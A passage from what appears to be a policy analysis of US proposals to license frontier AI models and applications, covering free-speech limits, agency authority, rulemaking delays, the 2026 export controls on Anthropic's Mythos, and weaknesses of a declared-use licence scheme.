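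Their analysis is about approving models, and declared purposes would probably make an application licence harder to defend. The amount of computation used triggers a training licence, and that has nothing to do with any message. But if officials could approve a tool for writing business letters and refuse one for writing political speeches, they would be choosing between kinds of speech. The Center for American Progress worries about a related abuse, in which an administration secretly demands changes to a model's content before allowing its release. It notes that President Trump had already issued an order against "woke AI".

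Courts have been more tolerant of licensing when software serves a regulated profession. Mark and Scher cite *Vartuli*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that sellers of software giving trading advice register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That precedent would help defend a licence requirement for the brokerage firm's trading program, but would be less helpful for a general assistant. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the regulator to named dangers and forbidding it to consider viewpoints.

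### Why a new law would be needed

CAISI couldn't issue application licences on its own. It is part of NIST, whose founding statute lets it develop voluntary standards but not enforce them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI would raise a major question. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a safe substitute, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict the release of software.

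A new statute would also bring delays. Before an agency adopts a significant rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. Together, these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments.

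If the regulator wants ten or more companies to fill in the same form, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the budget office's final review is included. A frontier developer could release two or three models in that time.

They recommend that Congress exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. This would make the regulator faster, but outsiders would lose the chance to see a draft standard and point out its mistakes. Congress could instead let an urgent rule take effect immediately and require the regulator to invite comments afterwards. The rule would expire on a set date unless the regulator renewed it.

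Mark and Scher expect courts to require a hearing before the regulator takes away a company's licence, except in an emergency. The Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food first and hear the owner's objections later, and Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would apply to a dangerous model. They also suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that nobody acquires a permanent right. If 100,000 products had two-year application licences, the regulator would have to handle about 50,000 renewals a year on top of new licence requests.

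### Licensing without published standards

Critics of the 2026 restrictions say that the government created a licensing system without the protections of a formal one. Londoño (2026) opposes drug-style approval for AI in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. But he argues that under a formal system, regulators would at least have to give technical reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. He calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", because no developer knows what makes a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

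The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, reaches much the same conclusion. It accepts that the government may have had a legitimate reason to act against Mythos, but it is concerned that a president could use secret standards to punish one company and favour another, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

Good evidence supports the complaint about secrecy. Just Security noted that the government had not published its order to Anthropic, the reason for it or its legal basis, and inferred that the government had probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter later became public. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

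Lawyers also disagreed about whether export law applied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. When the letter appeared, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reports. He argued that a person who types a question into a chatbot doesn't receive the model. Harvard Law Review adds that the user does receive the model's answers, but the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers. No court seems to have settled the question before Commerce withdrew the controls.

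It is harder to judge whether the executive order's scheme is really voluntary. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the scheme's incentives push companies to take part. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to decline after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI went along with the request about GPT-5.6 but objected to such a process as a long-term default. In September Altman called the review of a later model, Astra, "productive", so at least one developer was willing to work with the system.

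Smaller companies may find it harder to decide whether to join the scheme. In August the White House prepared to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if officials never published it, companies outside the briefing would have to decide without seeing it.

Several of the critics want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute, though they disagree about how much power it should give the government. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the decision. Londoño wants rules limited to significant risks. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* calls for clear standards under civilian control and warns that companies will hold back new models if they can't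 tell what will provoke the government. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

These arguments support a law on dangerous models more than a licence for each application. The government was worried about what Fable could do, and a declaration that customers would use it for writing or programming would not have addressed that concern.

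### Which flaws could drafting fix?

Congress could fix much of ControlAI's proposal. It could list the uses that need a full review, define "substantially similar", and set a deadline for each decision. It could also set penalties for false declarations, give applicants a right of appeal, require a separate account for each licensed product, and cover products built on foreign models. Some of these fixes would conflict. For example, if applications were approved automatically whenever the regulator missed a deadline, a dangerous one could get through unread amid a flood of weak ones. The regulator could reject overdue applications instead, but then honest companies would be refused licences because it was short of staff. A sensible law might approve low-risk uses by default and ban the sale of products for the listed uses until the regulator decides.

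Other flaws come from relying on declared use at all, since a declaration doesn't show what the model can do or what other people want from it. Better wording can't show whether a user who asks a model to find flaws in software means to fix them, and it can't make someone who plans to commit a crime with downloaded weights apply for a licence.

General assistants remain the hardest case, because a purpose broad enough to describe them accurately gives the regulator almost no information. Congress could reasonably leave them out of the application licence and regulate them through duties on the model, but the licence would then not cover the products that give the most people access to a model's full range of abilities.
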